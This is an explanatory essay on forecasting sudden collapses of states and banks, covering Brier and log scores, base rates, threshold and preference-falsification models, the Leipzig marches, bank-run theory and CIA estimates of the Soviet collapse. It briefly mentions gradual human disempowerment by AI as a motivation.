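# Forecasting sudden institutional collapse, and what the record teaches about warning signs of losing control to AI

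## What counts as a sudden collapse and how a forecast of one is scored

States, armies and banks sometimes collapse within weeks or days after years of apparent stability. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the Afghan army stopped fighting in the summer of 2021, and Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, failed in March 2023, a day after its depositors began rushing to withdraw their money. Governments, scholars and investors have long tried to foresee such collapses, using intelligence estimates, expert judgement, statistical models, balance sheets, market prices and signals in time series. Some of these attempts succeeded and many failed, and enough were recorded to compare them. The comparison also matters to people who study AI, some of whom argue that humans could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state to AI systems ("gradual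 disempowerment"). They want to know which signs, if any, would reveal this early enough to act.

### Terms

An institution collapses suddenly when it loses its ability to command obedience, payment or trust over a period of a few days to about two years. Silicon Valley Bank qualifies, and so does Yugoslavia, where two republics declared independence in June 1991, others followed, and the federation did not recover. A century of imperial decline is too slow to count. An election that replaces the people in office doesn't count either, because everyone still obeys the office.

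Structural vulnerability means the slow-changing conditions that make a collapse possible. Yugoslavia was vulnerable because its federal system was split along ethnic lines. Silicon Valley Bank's vulnerability came from its management and its balance sheet. Its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, and the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* on the failure lists critical deficiencies in how the bank handled governance, liquidity (the means to meet withdrawals) and interest-rate risk.

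A trigger is the event that starts a collapse in an institution that is already vulnerable. In Tunisia it was the self-immolation of Mohammed Bouazizi in December 2010. The protests that followed surprised the US government, as Inboden notes in *Ascertaining a Strategic Surprise* (2019), and President Ben Ali fled within a month. At Silicon Valley Bank it was the bank's announcement on 8 March 2023 that it had sold securities at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, managers expected another $100 billion to go the day after, and on 10 March the state regulator closed the bank. Banks announce losses every quarter and mostly survive, so a forecaster can learn little from a trigger without already knowing about the vulnerability.

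A warning is a forecast that reaches someone who could act on it. In October 1990 the US National Intelligence Council issued a National Intelligence Estimate (a forecast agreed among the US intelligence agencies, with dissents noted) which predicted that Yugoslavia's federal system would be gone within a year and that severe violence between communities would follow. Both predictions came true, but the estimate had little effect on US policy, as Riehle recounts in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (2025). Senior officials considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia, they were preoccupied with the Soviet Union, and the estimate itself concluded that Washington could do little. In the bank's case, the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had identified some of the weaknesses but had not done enough about them. Because of cases like these, *Beyond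 the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) grades warnings separately on analysis, delivery and reception, each by degrees. The Yugoslav estimate would do very well on analysis and badly on reception.

Lead time is the time between a warning and the event, or between the warning and the last moment at which action would help. For Yugoslavia it was about eight months. Anyone who first noticed the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank on the morning of 9 March had roughly a day. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), a paper on forecasting abrupt changes in the climate, gives a condition that also applies to institutions. The lead time, from the warning at *t*ₚ to the start of the change at *t*ₜᵢₚ, must be longer than the time it takes to make a decision and carry it out. Otherwise, even a correct warning cannot prevent the event.

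### Three questions in one

Asking whether a collapse "was predicted" can mean asking whether anyone saw that the institution was vulnerable, said it would fall within a stated period, or named the date. A forecaster who correctly judges that an institution is vulnerable can still be very bad at predicting when it will fall.

The argument over the CIA and the Soviet Union shows how easily the questions are confused. Critics rank the Soviet dissolution among America's great intelligence failures. CIA analysts reply, in Riehle's account, that they had reported the weakening economy, the growing unrest and the forces pulling the republics apart, and that nobody could have foreseen Mikhail Gorbachev's television address of 25 December 1991. That reply addresses vulnerability and the exact date, but not what a policymaker in 1989 or 1990 most needed to know, which was how likely a dissolution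 was within, say, two years.

The timing of an event is hard to forecast even when somebody has set a date. *Strategic Warning*, an article by the veteran US warning analyst Grabo, cites a review of 162 military operations with a planned day of attack. About 44% of them started late and 5% early. In 1945 the Japanese army in Manchuria watched Soviet forces build up for seven months. It correctly judged that they would attack and that they would be ready at any time after 1 August, but it still had no immediate warning of the assault on the night of 8 August. Bank runs and uprisings usually have no planner, so there may be no set date to discover.

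At the other extreme, a forecast with no time limit can never be proved wrong. Du Plessis and colleagues argue this about tipping points, levels beyond which a change feeds itself and is hard or impossible to reverse. They argue that a prediction that a system will tip at some unspecified time is not really testable. The question worth scoring is therefore whether the institution will fall within a stated period.

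Much of the intelligence record does not allow even this. Abbot Smith, a CIA analyst who later directed the office that wrote the estimates, tried to work out their "batting average" by counting right and wrong judgements, but found he could not. Some forecasts had no date, some concerned matters on which no confirming evidence ever arrived, and some were so heavily hedged that no outcome could contradict them. More recently, Mandel and Barnes, whose work Riehle cites, found a Canadian intelligence unit remarkably accurate, but only about 80% of its forecasts were clear enough to score.

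### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

A yes-or-no forecast for a stated period can turn out in four ways. The forecaster predicts a collapse that happens (a hit), predicts one that does not happen (a false alarm), fails to predict one that happens (a miss), or correctly predicts no collapse. How often each outcome occurs depends on the forecaster's skill and on the base rate, which is how often collapses occur in a defined group of cases over a defined period. When collapses are rare, it depends mostly on the base rate.

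Suppose that 3 of 160 states collapse in a given year, a base rate of just under 2%. A model flags 80% of the states that will collapse and wrongly flags 20% of the others. On average the year looks like this:

| | Collapses | Survives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2.4 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| Not flagged | 0.6 | 125.6 | 126.2 |
| Total | 3 | 157 | 160 |

The model produces 2.4 hits and about 31 false alarms, so about 1 alarm in 14 is right. This surprises most people at first, because a model that catches 80% of collapses sounds as if it should be right four times out of five. But collapses are so rare that 20% of the cases without one outnumber 80% of the cases with one. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 20% to 5%, without losing any hits, would make nearly 1 alarm in 4 right.

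The model is still useful. A flagged state has about a 7% chance of collapse and an unflagged one about 0.5%, a ratio of roughly fifteen to one. As a rule of thumb, a precaution that would prevent the collapse is worth taking in a flagged state if it costs less than a fourteenth of the damage. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that a free precaution is worth taking whether or not the state is flagged.

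False alarms also make later warnings less credible. Hitler reportedly postponed his attack on Western Europe 29 times, and Colonel Hans Oster of German counterintelligence told the Dutch about nearly every date. When Oster gave them a week's notice of the real one, 10 May 1940, they did not alert their forces. Grabo's example is hard to score because most of Oster's "false" alarms reported real plans that Hitler then postponed. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* describes the resulting dilemma, in which analysts warn too late if they wait for hard evidence and lack the credibility to prompt action if they don't.

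Base rates depend on which cases are counted. If the modeller dropped the 120 most stable states from the example and all three collapses fell among the remaining 40, the base rate would rise from under 2% to 7.5% without anyone knowing more about the risk. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a 2022 paper by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scored forecasts that experts had made decades earlier. The researchers had to choose which cases to count when they picked countries that might acquire nuclear weapons. Including Iceland and Fiji would have made change look rarer and the forecasters' task look easier.

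### Scores for probabilities and rankings

Many forecasters give a probability instead of a yes or no. The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who puts 90% on an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% every time always scores 0.25.

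The average Brier score is a poor measure of skill when events are rare. In the example of the 160 states, a person who knows nothing and writes 0% for every state averages 0.0188. Writing the base rate for every state gives 0.0184. A forecaster who uses the model properly, with 7% for flagged states and 0.5% for the rest, gets 0.0177, which improves on the base rate by only 0.0007. A low Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with what "nothing will change" or the base rate would have scored on the same cases. Tetlock and colleagues use both as benchmarks.

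The Brier score also penalizes forecasters too lightly for dismissing a disaster that then happens. A forecast of 1% scores 0.98 and a forecast of 0.1% scores only slightly worse, at 0.998. The logarithmic score, which is −ln *f* when an event given probability *f* happens, separates them more (4.6 against 6.9) and gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for cataclysms for this reason.

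Both scores combine calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Someone who gives every state the base rate is well calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which state to watch.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures only how well a model tells failures from survivors. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen case that failed above a randomly chosen case that did not, so guessing scores 50%. Given one collapsing state and one survivor, the model in the example flags only the collapsing one 64% of the time, flags only the survivor 4% of the time, and treats the two alike the other 32%. Counting half the ties as correct gives an AUC of 80%, even though thirteen out of fourteen of the model's alarms are false. Researchers who predict bank failures often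 report AUC, and a reader who sees a high value should check how rare the failures were. Du Plessis and colleagues also caution that AUC can mislead when one kind of case greatly outnumbers the other.

### How small risks add up

A risk that looks negligible over one year may not be negligible over a generation. If the chance of collapse is *p* in each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one collapse in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. At 2% a year, the chance is about 40% over 25 years. Adding up the yearly risks would give 50%, which is too high. People who anchor on the yearly figure estimate far too low a total. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century.

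The formula assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, so it can mislead when someone applies it to the average risk of a mixed group. Suppose half the states in a group have a 4% yearly risk of collapse and the other half have none. The average starts at 2%, and the formula would predict that about 40% of the group will collapse within 25 years. Only about 32% will, because the average risk among the surviving states drops as the fragile ones collapse.

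Compounding also makes persistent pessimists look more skilled than they are. At a base rate of 2% a year, a commentator who predicts a state's collapse every January has a 40% chance of being right within 25 years, even without knowing anything else about the state.

### Famous misses, lone prophets and hindsight

For every such pessimist who turns out to be right, there are others who were wrong and have been forgotten. If a thousand commentators each picked one of the 160 states at random, about nineteen would name a state that did collapse that year, and those nineteen would get the press attention. To tell whether they had insight or luck, we need their other forecasts and the forecasts of the 981 who were wrong.

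Lists of famous misses have the same defect in reverse, because they leave out the correct forecasts. In the example, a forecaster who never predicts a collapse will make three errors that become well known and 157 correct forecasts that get no attention. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its own assessments of communist intentions and judged 25 correct, 3 wrong and 8 "not yet proved incorrect". The committee had also missed the Berlin Blockade and the North Korean invasion of the South altogether. A fair judgment of its record has to include both the tally and these misses. Ikani finds that the scholarship focuses heavily on single cases of failure, partly because successes tend to stay secret.

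Studying only the institutions that fell is also misleading. Over ten years like the one in the example, 30 states would collapse, and the model would have flagged 24 of them beforehand. A historian who examined only those 30 would think the model was excellent and would miss its 314 false alarms, which involved states that survived. Du Plessis and colleagues call this a form of the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses how often a warning precedes a collapse with how often a collapse follows a warning.

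Survivors are hard to score because some of them survived as a result of the warning. Riehle quotes the Estonian general Martin Herem, who told his intelligence chief that "Failure is written into your job description". If the chief warns of war and the army mobilises, the enemy may decide not to attack, and the warning will look like a false alarm. No statistical method fully corrects for this. The best an evaluator can do is check what people did after each alarm before counting it as false.

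People also misremember their own forecasts. A chapter by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer (CIA, 1999) reviews experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. Before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972, 119 people estimated the chances of various outcomes. Three to six months later, 84% of them remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. In another set of experiments, people read a short account of a historical conflict and judged the likelihood of four possible endings. Telling them that one ending was the true one roughly doubled the probability they gave it, and they were largely unaware of the effect. Warning people about the bias did not remove it. The subjects were students, and Heuer's own small trial with intelligence analysts was inconclusive, though it pointed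 the same way.

An inquiry after a collapse is therefore likely to judge the forecasters too harshly, while the forecasters remember knowing more than they did. The CIA's *On Warning* adds that officials who received repeated warnings sometimes will not admit it. Heuer advises investigators to ask whether the opposite outcome, had it occurred, would have looked predictable from the information available at the time. That question is easier to answer honestly when there is a dated, written forecast, preferably one that includes a number.

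## Why institutions that look stable can fall within days

Anger at a government or losses at a bank usually build up over years, yet the collapse itself can take days. Most explanations start from the fact that people watch one another. Joining a protest is dangerous for the first ten people but fairly safe for the hundred-thousandth, and leaving money in a weak bank makes sense only while others leave theirs. When a decision depends on how many others have already made it, a few people acting differently can lead everyone else to do the same.

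### Thresholds

The simplest version comes from the sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the number (or share) of others who must act before that person will. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join in. The two crowds differ by only one person, yet newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

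Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) the share acting at time *t*. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Nothing here is random, so anyone who knew every threshold could calculate the outcome, but they would need to know the thresholds very precisely. Granovetter gave 100 people normally distributed thresholds with an average of 25 and varied only the spread. As the standard deviation rose towards 12.2, the final number of rioters gradually increased to about six. Just past 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100. The average threshold never changed, so a survey of average opinion would have missed the shift.

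Who happens to turn up also matters. Suppose a city's population has thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. In 37% of crowds, nobody has a threshold of zero, so nobody riots. In another 14%, one person has a threshold of zero but nobody has a threshold of 1%, so that person riots alone. About half of all crowds therefore have at most one rioter, while some of the others have many. An analyst comparing a quiet evening with a violent one would look for a cause, even though the crowds differed only in who happened to turn up.

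The frequency of riots is easier to forecast than any single riot. If each gathering has a 10% chance of turning into a large riot, a city with ten gatherings has a 65% chance of at least one. Small yearly risks compound in the same way into large ones over a generation.

Granovetter's model also assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly, which real people don't. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) replaced the strict rule with a probability of joining that rises smoothly and passes 50% at the threshold. In one of their settings, a person with threshold 2 who sees one rioter has about a 45% chance of joining anyway, so a protest can get past the gap that stopped it in the original example. In their simulations, this added randomness removed most of the unpredictability. Groups with a strong shared interest in acting usually acted, despite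 small gaps in their thresholds. Some groups with too few instigators also got started because somebody joined by chance. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that this "spontaneous instigation" may explain surprises such as the Soviet collapse. If they are right, it is worth measuring how strongly people share an interest in acting, even though chance still determines when somebody starts.

### Preference falsification

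Thresholds are harder to estimate under a repressive government because people often hide their views. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) built a theory of revolution on preference falsification, which means publicly expressing support that one does not privately feel. Each person in his model weighs the rewards and punishments for backing the government or the opposition against the discomfort of hiding their real view. Each side can offer more rewards and punishments as it grows, and the discomfort increases with the gap between what a person believes and what they say in public. While the opposition looks tiny, even people who hate the government praise it out of prudence. If the opposition starts to grow, those who hate the government most switch first, which makes switching safer for the next most hostile, and so on.

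Two of Kuran's numerical examples show why outsiders miss the danger. In both, the opposition starts with no open support. In the first, it would end up with 80% support if people came to expect it to have more than 50%. If they expected less than 50%, fewer people would join than expected, and support would fall back to zero. In the second example, the threshold is only 20%, and beyond it everyone would end up supporting the opposition. Kuran measures "revolutionary potential" as the size of the eventual shift minus the size of the push needed to start it, which is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 in the first example and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in the second. The second government is much more vulnerable, but people behave the same way in public in both countries. Private discontent can even grow without anyone starting to protest.

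Kuran's main historical case is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the shah left, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would survive the unrest. As late as December 1978, Khomeini's lieutenants were looking for a country to take him when his French visa expired the following April. Lenin made a similar mistake in early 1917, when he predicted from Switzerland that his generation would die before the revolution came to Russia. These people were well informed and had every reason to want the right answer, which suggests that the information they needed was hidden from everyone.

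Kuran identifies one visible danger sign, which is that the government has recently relaxed repression. This happened in France before 1789 and in Iran in the late 1970s, and it made opposition safer and let people see how common it was. But he doesn't count the governments that relaxed repression and survived, so we can't tell from his cases how often the sign would be a false alarm.

In 1989 Kuran hoped that surveys might soon track revolutionary potential. After the East European revolutions later that year, he emphasized the limits of prediction more. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he argued that people who hid their dislike of communism had misled everyone, including themselves. He stated his conclusion in the title of a later article, *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (Kuran, 1995).

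### Leipzig, autumn 1989

In the best-known test of these ideas, *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann analysed 42 Monday marches in Leipzig, East Germany, between 1989 and 1991. Soviet troops had crushed a revolt of 500,000 East Germans in 1953, and the country then had no mass demonstrations until 1989. Lohmann uses "informational cascade" to mean a process in which people learn from each other's actions something they could not safely ask about.

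East Germans knew whether their own experience of the regime was good or bad, but few knew whether it was typical until they saw a large march. *Information Cascades and the Iranian Protests* (2009), a post on the political scientists' blog The Monkey Cage, explains that it mattered a great deal who marched. Onlookers learned almost nothing from committed dissidents, who would have protested anyway. But when ordinary, moderate people took the risk, onlookers learned that people like themselves were unhappy too. Turnout also mattered relative to what people had expected, so a crowd of 20,000 means more after a crowd of 5,000 than after one of 100,000.

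The first march around Leipzig's ring road, on 25 September 1989, drew about 5,000 people. The police seem to have been unprepared and did not intervene, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's local history page *September 25, 1989*. A week later up to 20,000 marched, which showed that the first crowd was not a one-off. On 9 October thousands of security personnel were on duty and rumours spread that they would use force, according to Revolution89's *WE are the People!* Tens of thousands marched regardless. No group had organized the gathering, and the authorities did not try to crack down, according to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (Opp, Voss and Gern, 1995). That evening East Germans learned that a great many of their neighbours would take a serious risk and that the government would not stop them.

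Turnout then rose to 120,000 on 16 October, according to European History Online's *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig, 1989*. The Communist Party's leader, Erich Honecker, resigned that week. On 23 October an estimated 250,000 people came out. They were also protesting against his successor, Egon Krenz, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*, so a change of leader was clearly not going to satisfy them. The marches peaked on 6 November at more than 300,000 people, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later, just over six weeks after this sequence began.

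The pattern fits Lohmann's theory well, including the later decline in turnout, when people had less left to learn from the marches. But the marchers had also got much of what they wanted, which would explain the decline just as well. People were also learning both how many others opposed the regime and whether the police would shoot, and turnout figures alone can't separate the effects of the two. Lohmann acknowledges that her model leaves out what marchers inferred from the behaviour of the police, which may have been the more important lesson on 9 October.

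Asking the participants doesn't settle it either. Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed 1,300 Leipzigers in late 1990, and many recalled believing that their own participation would make a difference. In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997), a review of their book, Lohmann objected that by then everyone knew the protests had succeeded, and she doubted that people would have given the same answers after a failed revolution.

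The Iranian protests of June 2009 are a useful comparison because the government survived. During the protests, The Monkey Cage suggested that Iran was less open to this kind of cascade than East Germany had been. Iran had some reformist newspapers and a freer civil society, so Iranians already had a rough idea of what others thought and would learn less from a march. One correct guess is weak evidence, and the government also used force. But the example does show that the theory can rank countries by risk, since people can learn more from a march where they know less about each other's views.

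### One group of people, several outcomes

In Granovetter's basic model, a given set of thresholds leads to one outcome. If people must instead guess what others will do, the same group can reach different outcomes. Lohmann (1997) gives an example with ten people, at least three of whom must revolt to bring down a regime. Success is worth 1 to each person, and each has a private cost of taking part, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Three patterns of behaviour are self-consistent: everyone stays at home, each person takes part with a probability of 3.6%, or each does so with a probability of 28%. The revolt succeeds 0%, about 0.5% or about 57% of the time, depending on which pattern people expect. A forecaster could know everyone's preferences and costs and still not know which of the three success rates to predict.

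The standard theory of bank runs has the same structure. In a run, customers rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to withdraw theirs. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the theory in 1983, and it reappeared as *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 2000). Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and invest the money in assets that are hard to sell quickly. This helps customers, who don't know when they will need cash, but it exposes the bank to runs.

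Suppose a bank owes 1 to each of 100 depositors. Its assets will be worth 110 if it keeps them and 80 if it has to sell them today. Depositors who withdraw today get 1 each until the money runs out, and those who wait share whatever is left.

| Depositors who withdraw today | Value of the assets the bank keeps | Depositors who wait | Each one who waits gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 100 | 1.10 |
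| 20 | 82.5 | 80 | 1.03 |
| 40 | 55 | 60 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 27.5 | 40 | 0.69 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

If nobody else withdraws, waiting pays 1.10 and is the better choice. But each withdrawal forces the bank to sell assets at a loss, which falls on those who wait. Once 27 people withdraw, those who wait get less than 1, so every other depositor would do better to withdraw too. If everyone tries to withdraw, the first 80 get their money and the last 20 get nothing. Either outcome can happen because depositors expect it, even though the bank's assets are the same in both. Deposit insurance removes the reason to run, because a depositor who is sure of getting at least 1 gains nothing by being first in line.

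The theory explains how a solvent bank can fail in a day, but it gives no probability that this will happen. Any event that makes depositors nervous could in principle start a run, even one unrelated to the bank.

### How weak fundamentals make runs more likely

Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, changed the model so that the bank's fundamentals determine whether a run occurs. To see how, let the value of the bank's assets vary, and suppose that a quick sale always brings in 73% of what the assets would be worth if kept, as in the example. There are then three zones:

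- Below 100, the bank is insolvent. Waiting pays less than 1 even if nobody else withdraws, so everyone withdraws.
- Above 137.5, the bank is safe. Even a quick sale would raise enough to pay every depositor, so nobody has a reason to rush.
- Between 100 and 137.5, the bank is run-prone. It survives if depositors stay and fails if they all leave.

The bank worth 110 is in the run-prone zone. If every depositor knew the exact value of its assets, Diamond and Dybvig's problem would remain, because depositors could either stay or run. Goldstein and Pauzner instead give each depositor a private, slightly inaccurate signal of the bank's health. A depositor whose signal is just above 100 thinks the bank is probably solvent, but knows that some others have seen signals below 100 and will withdraw, so withdrawing is safer. Depositors with slightly better signals can anticipate this and withdraw too,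 and the same reasoning applies to still higher signals. Similar reasoning works down from the safe zone, where depositors are sure to stay. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, and depositors run if their signals fall below it.

In the example, a depositor whose signal is exactly at the cutoff cannot tell whether most others have seen better or worse signals, so treats every possible number of withdrawals as equally likely. If depositors care only about their average payout, the cutoff is about 127, the asset value at which withdrawing and waiting are equally attractive. The bank worth 110 would therefore suffer a run, although it is solvent and would survive if its depositors stayed.

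Given a range of likely asset values, a forecaster can estimate the probability that a bank will fall below its cutoff. In a later model of the same type, *Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence of Credit and Run Risk*, the cutoff depends on the deposit contract, the balance sheet and the bank's profitability, all of which a supervisor can examine. The run is still sudden, because a fall in asset value from 128 to 126 takes the example bank from no withdrawals to a full run. The result also depends on depositors having different information. When a bank makes a public announcement that they all read at once, as Silicon Valley Bank did, a run and no run may again both be possible. Estimating how often real runs hit otherwise sound banks requires historical data.

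### Can anyone forecast a collapse?

Kuran's case for pessimism is strongest when it comes to predicting dates. If the start of a revolution depends on hidden thresholds, or on what people expect of one another, there may be no evidence from which anyone could have predicted the day or even the year. The French sociologist Chazel, reviewing the debate, gives this view some credit because it is so uncertain whether people will mobilize. Khomeini's doubts and the chance makeup of Granovetter's crowds also support it.

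Some countries and banks may still be easier to judge than others. In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, a weak bank is more likely to suffer a run than a strong one, and Kuran's measure ranks governments by how small a push would bring them down. That ranking may not work everywhere. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models how violent vanguards mobilize the public and finds one equilibrium in which a revolution may happen and another in which it certainly won't. Structural conditions affect expected mobilization in the first. If some discontented countries are in the second, any model that relies on discontent will raise false alarms about them.

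A more serious problem is that Kuran's theory is hard to refute. A calm country fits the theory whether its people are content or hiding their anger. The theory explains why a revolution surprises everyone, but one that observers see coming falls outside it, because Kuran limits his 1989 article to unanticipated revolutions. Granovetter's model has a similar weakness. One can infer people's thresholds from the order in which they acted, but he concedes that this is "tautological" and explains little. Computer simulations, such as those in *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), can test whether Kuran's mechanism produces rare cascades, but they cannot show that it was at work in Tehran or Leipzig.

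A fair test would estimate thresholds in one place and use them to predict behaviour in another. Granovetter describes an attempt by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to relate women's thresholds to their personal characteristics, then predicted how adoption would spread in the other five. His predictions were worse than those of ordinary statistical methods when the characteristics explained less than half the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained a little more than half, and many were then almost exactly right. Some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the adoptions took place, which made the test easier than a real forecast. Even so, the result suggests that moderately good data on thresholds can be enough. Such data would be harder to get before a revolution,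 because people may be punished for honest answers and no comparable records exist in advance.

### What surveys can reveal

Anonymous polls can measure private discontent even in a dictatorship. Lohmann notes that East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research usually questioned more than 1,000 people at a time, in writing and in groups, so that nobody could trace an answer to the person who gave it. The samples were not representative by Western standards, but a poll repeated in the same way can still reveal a trend.

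Where people don't trust a promise of anonymity, researchers can use a list experiment. They randomly split respondents into two groups. For example, people in the first group see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. People in the second group see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the president". If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.6, about 60% of people support the president, and no one has revealed their own view. If 85% express support when asked directly, about 25 percentage points of that support are probably false.

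A list experiment is less precise than a direct question. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 for a direct question put to all 1,000. A list experiment can therefore detect widespread falsification but would miss a five-point fall in support from one month to the next. It also fails to protect anyone who agrees with every statement on the list, because their total reveals their answer to the sensitive one.

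Even a perfect measure of private opinion would not show how many others each person would need to see protesting before joining in. Two countries in which 60% of people secretly oppose the government can differ greatly in how many would march after seeing 5,000 others do so. Surveys can get a little closer by asking people what they think others believe. If most respondents privately oppose the government but think they are in a small minority, a single large demonstration could change their minds about the risk. That combination is a sign that the government is vulnerable, but it doesn't show when the government might fall.

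Kuran also warned that announcing a finding of high revolutionary potential might start a revolution, or might prompt the government to prevent one. According to The Monkey Cage, only senior party figures in East Germany had access to the survey data that suggested support was plummeting, and ordinary citizens did not find out until the marches.

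## Intelligence estimates of the Soviet collapse, 1977 to 1991

Foreign governments had no access to East Germany's secret surveys and relied on their own intelligence analysts. American analysts had been forecasting Soviet developments for about 40 years when the Soviet Union dissolved. The CIA has since released many of their last forecasts, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

Two events matter for scoring the estimates: the attempted coup and the end of the Soviet state. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, loosened censorship, central planning and the Communist Party's hold on power, and by 1990 several of the 15 republics were demanding independence. On 18 August 1991, two days before the planned signing of a treaty that would have given the republics more power, hardliners in his government detained him and tried to take over. Their coup failed within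 days. The republics then became independent, and the Soviet state ceased to exist at the end of December.

### How the agencies write an Estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is meant to give the president one agreed forecast instead of several competing ones. According to Fischer's *US Intelligence on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, 1989-1991*, the National Intelligence Council, whose 11 officers covered different regions and subjects, prepared the text with help from the CIA, the other agencies and outside experts. It then went out as the agencies' coordinated view, signed by the Director of Central Intelligence, who headed both the CIA and the intelligence community as a whole. The participants in the main Soviet Estimate of November 1989 were the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the State Department's intelligence bureau and the intelligence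 chiefs of the army, navy and air force.

An agency that cannot accept a judgement can dissent, usually in a footnote. In a typical case, the CIA's December 1988 Estimate, *Gorbachev's Economic Programs*, records that the agencies expected no substantial improvement in the Soviet economy over the next five years. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency added in a footnote that even uneven progress might be enough to meet the Soviet military's future needs.

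A single CIA office can also publish its own paper. Such a paper can be bolder because other agencies don't have to agree to it, but for the same reason it doesn't necessarily represent the view of the whole intelligence community.

A forecast of radical change could meet resistance even inside the CIA. Douglas MacEachin, who ran its Soviet analysis, told Congress in late 1988 that the agency had never really studied whether forces were building that could transform Soviet politics. If anyone had written such a study, he said, "we never would have been able to publish it", and people would have demanded his dismissal.

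### The slowing economy

In July 1977 the CIA reported that the Soviet economy faced serious strains over the coming decade. Its main argument, quoted in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse* (Berkowitz, 2008), was that the country had grown for a generation by putting ever more workers and capital into production. This would no longer produce enough growth to satisfy everyone with a claim on it, so Soviet leaders would face hard choices. In the December 1988 Estimate, the agencies explained that the method had stopped working because the labour force was growing more slowly, natural resources cost more to exploit, and central planning became less efficient as the economy became more complex. By the mid-1980s the defence sector also consumed 15 to 17% of national output.

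The 1977 report identified a structural vulnerability 14 years before the Soviet Union dissolved. It did not forecast collapse, and such a forecast would have been hard to derive from it, because a government can stay in power through decades of economic stagnation. Berkowitz argues that a more ruthless leader might have kept the Soviet Union going for another 10 or 15 years, and that a more flexible one might have managed a gentler transition for the party, as happened in China.

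The next important document was an Estimate of November 1985, in which the agencies described a slowing economy and a "complex of domestic maladies". But they wrote that these troubles would not challenge the Kremlin's system of political control or threaten the economy with collapse "over the next five years, and for the foreseeable future". Berkowitz points out that Estimates normally covered five years and that the Soviet collapse came just after that period ended.

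That defence is too generous, because the political part of the forecast failed within the five years. The Communist Party lost its constitutional guarantee of primacy in March 1990, and by early November the agencies were writing that its monopoly of power "is history". The economic part did better, since at that point the agencies still regarded an economic breakdown as only a possibility. In 1985 they had good reason to think a political crisis unlikely, as Gorbachev had barely begun. But they wrote that it would not happen, and even a forecast of 5% would have received a far better logarithmic score.

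### Autumn 1989: one analyst and the agreed view

In September 1989 Grey Hodnett, a senior analyst in the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis, wrote a much gloomier paper. Hodnett argued that Gorbachev was taking three gambles based on wishful thinking:

- He let non-Russian peoples voice their grievances, although many of them would never be satisfied with anything he could grant while keeping a strong union.
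- He put off price increases to avoid unrest, while the budget deficit, which had averaged 16.7 billion rubles a year in 1981–85, was heading for 126 billion.
- He took away the Communist Party's power to give orders before the newly elected councils could replace it.

Hodnett thought the odds were high that unrest would create strong pressure for a crackdown, perhaps within six months. If Gorbachev survived but failed to stabilize the country's finances and create markets, the long-run prospects were revolution, a hard-right takeover or "Ottomanization", meaning a slow decline in which the republics would break away piecemeal. Fear and anger among the Soviet elite could also lead to "an attempted coup, legal removal of Gorbachev, or even assassination". But the paper did not clearly warn of a coup, since Hodnett gave no odds for one and judged that Gorbachev's power looked secure for the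 time being.

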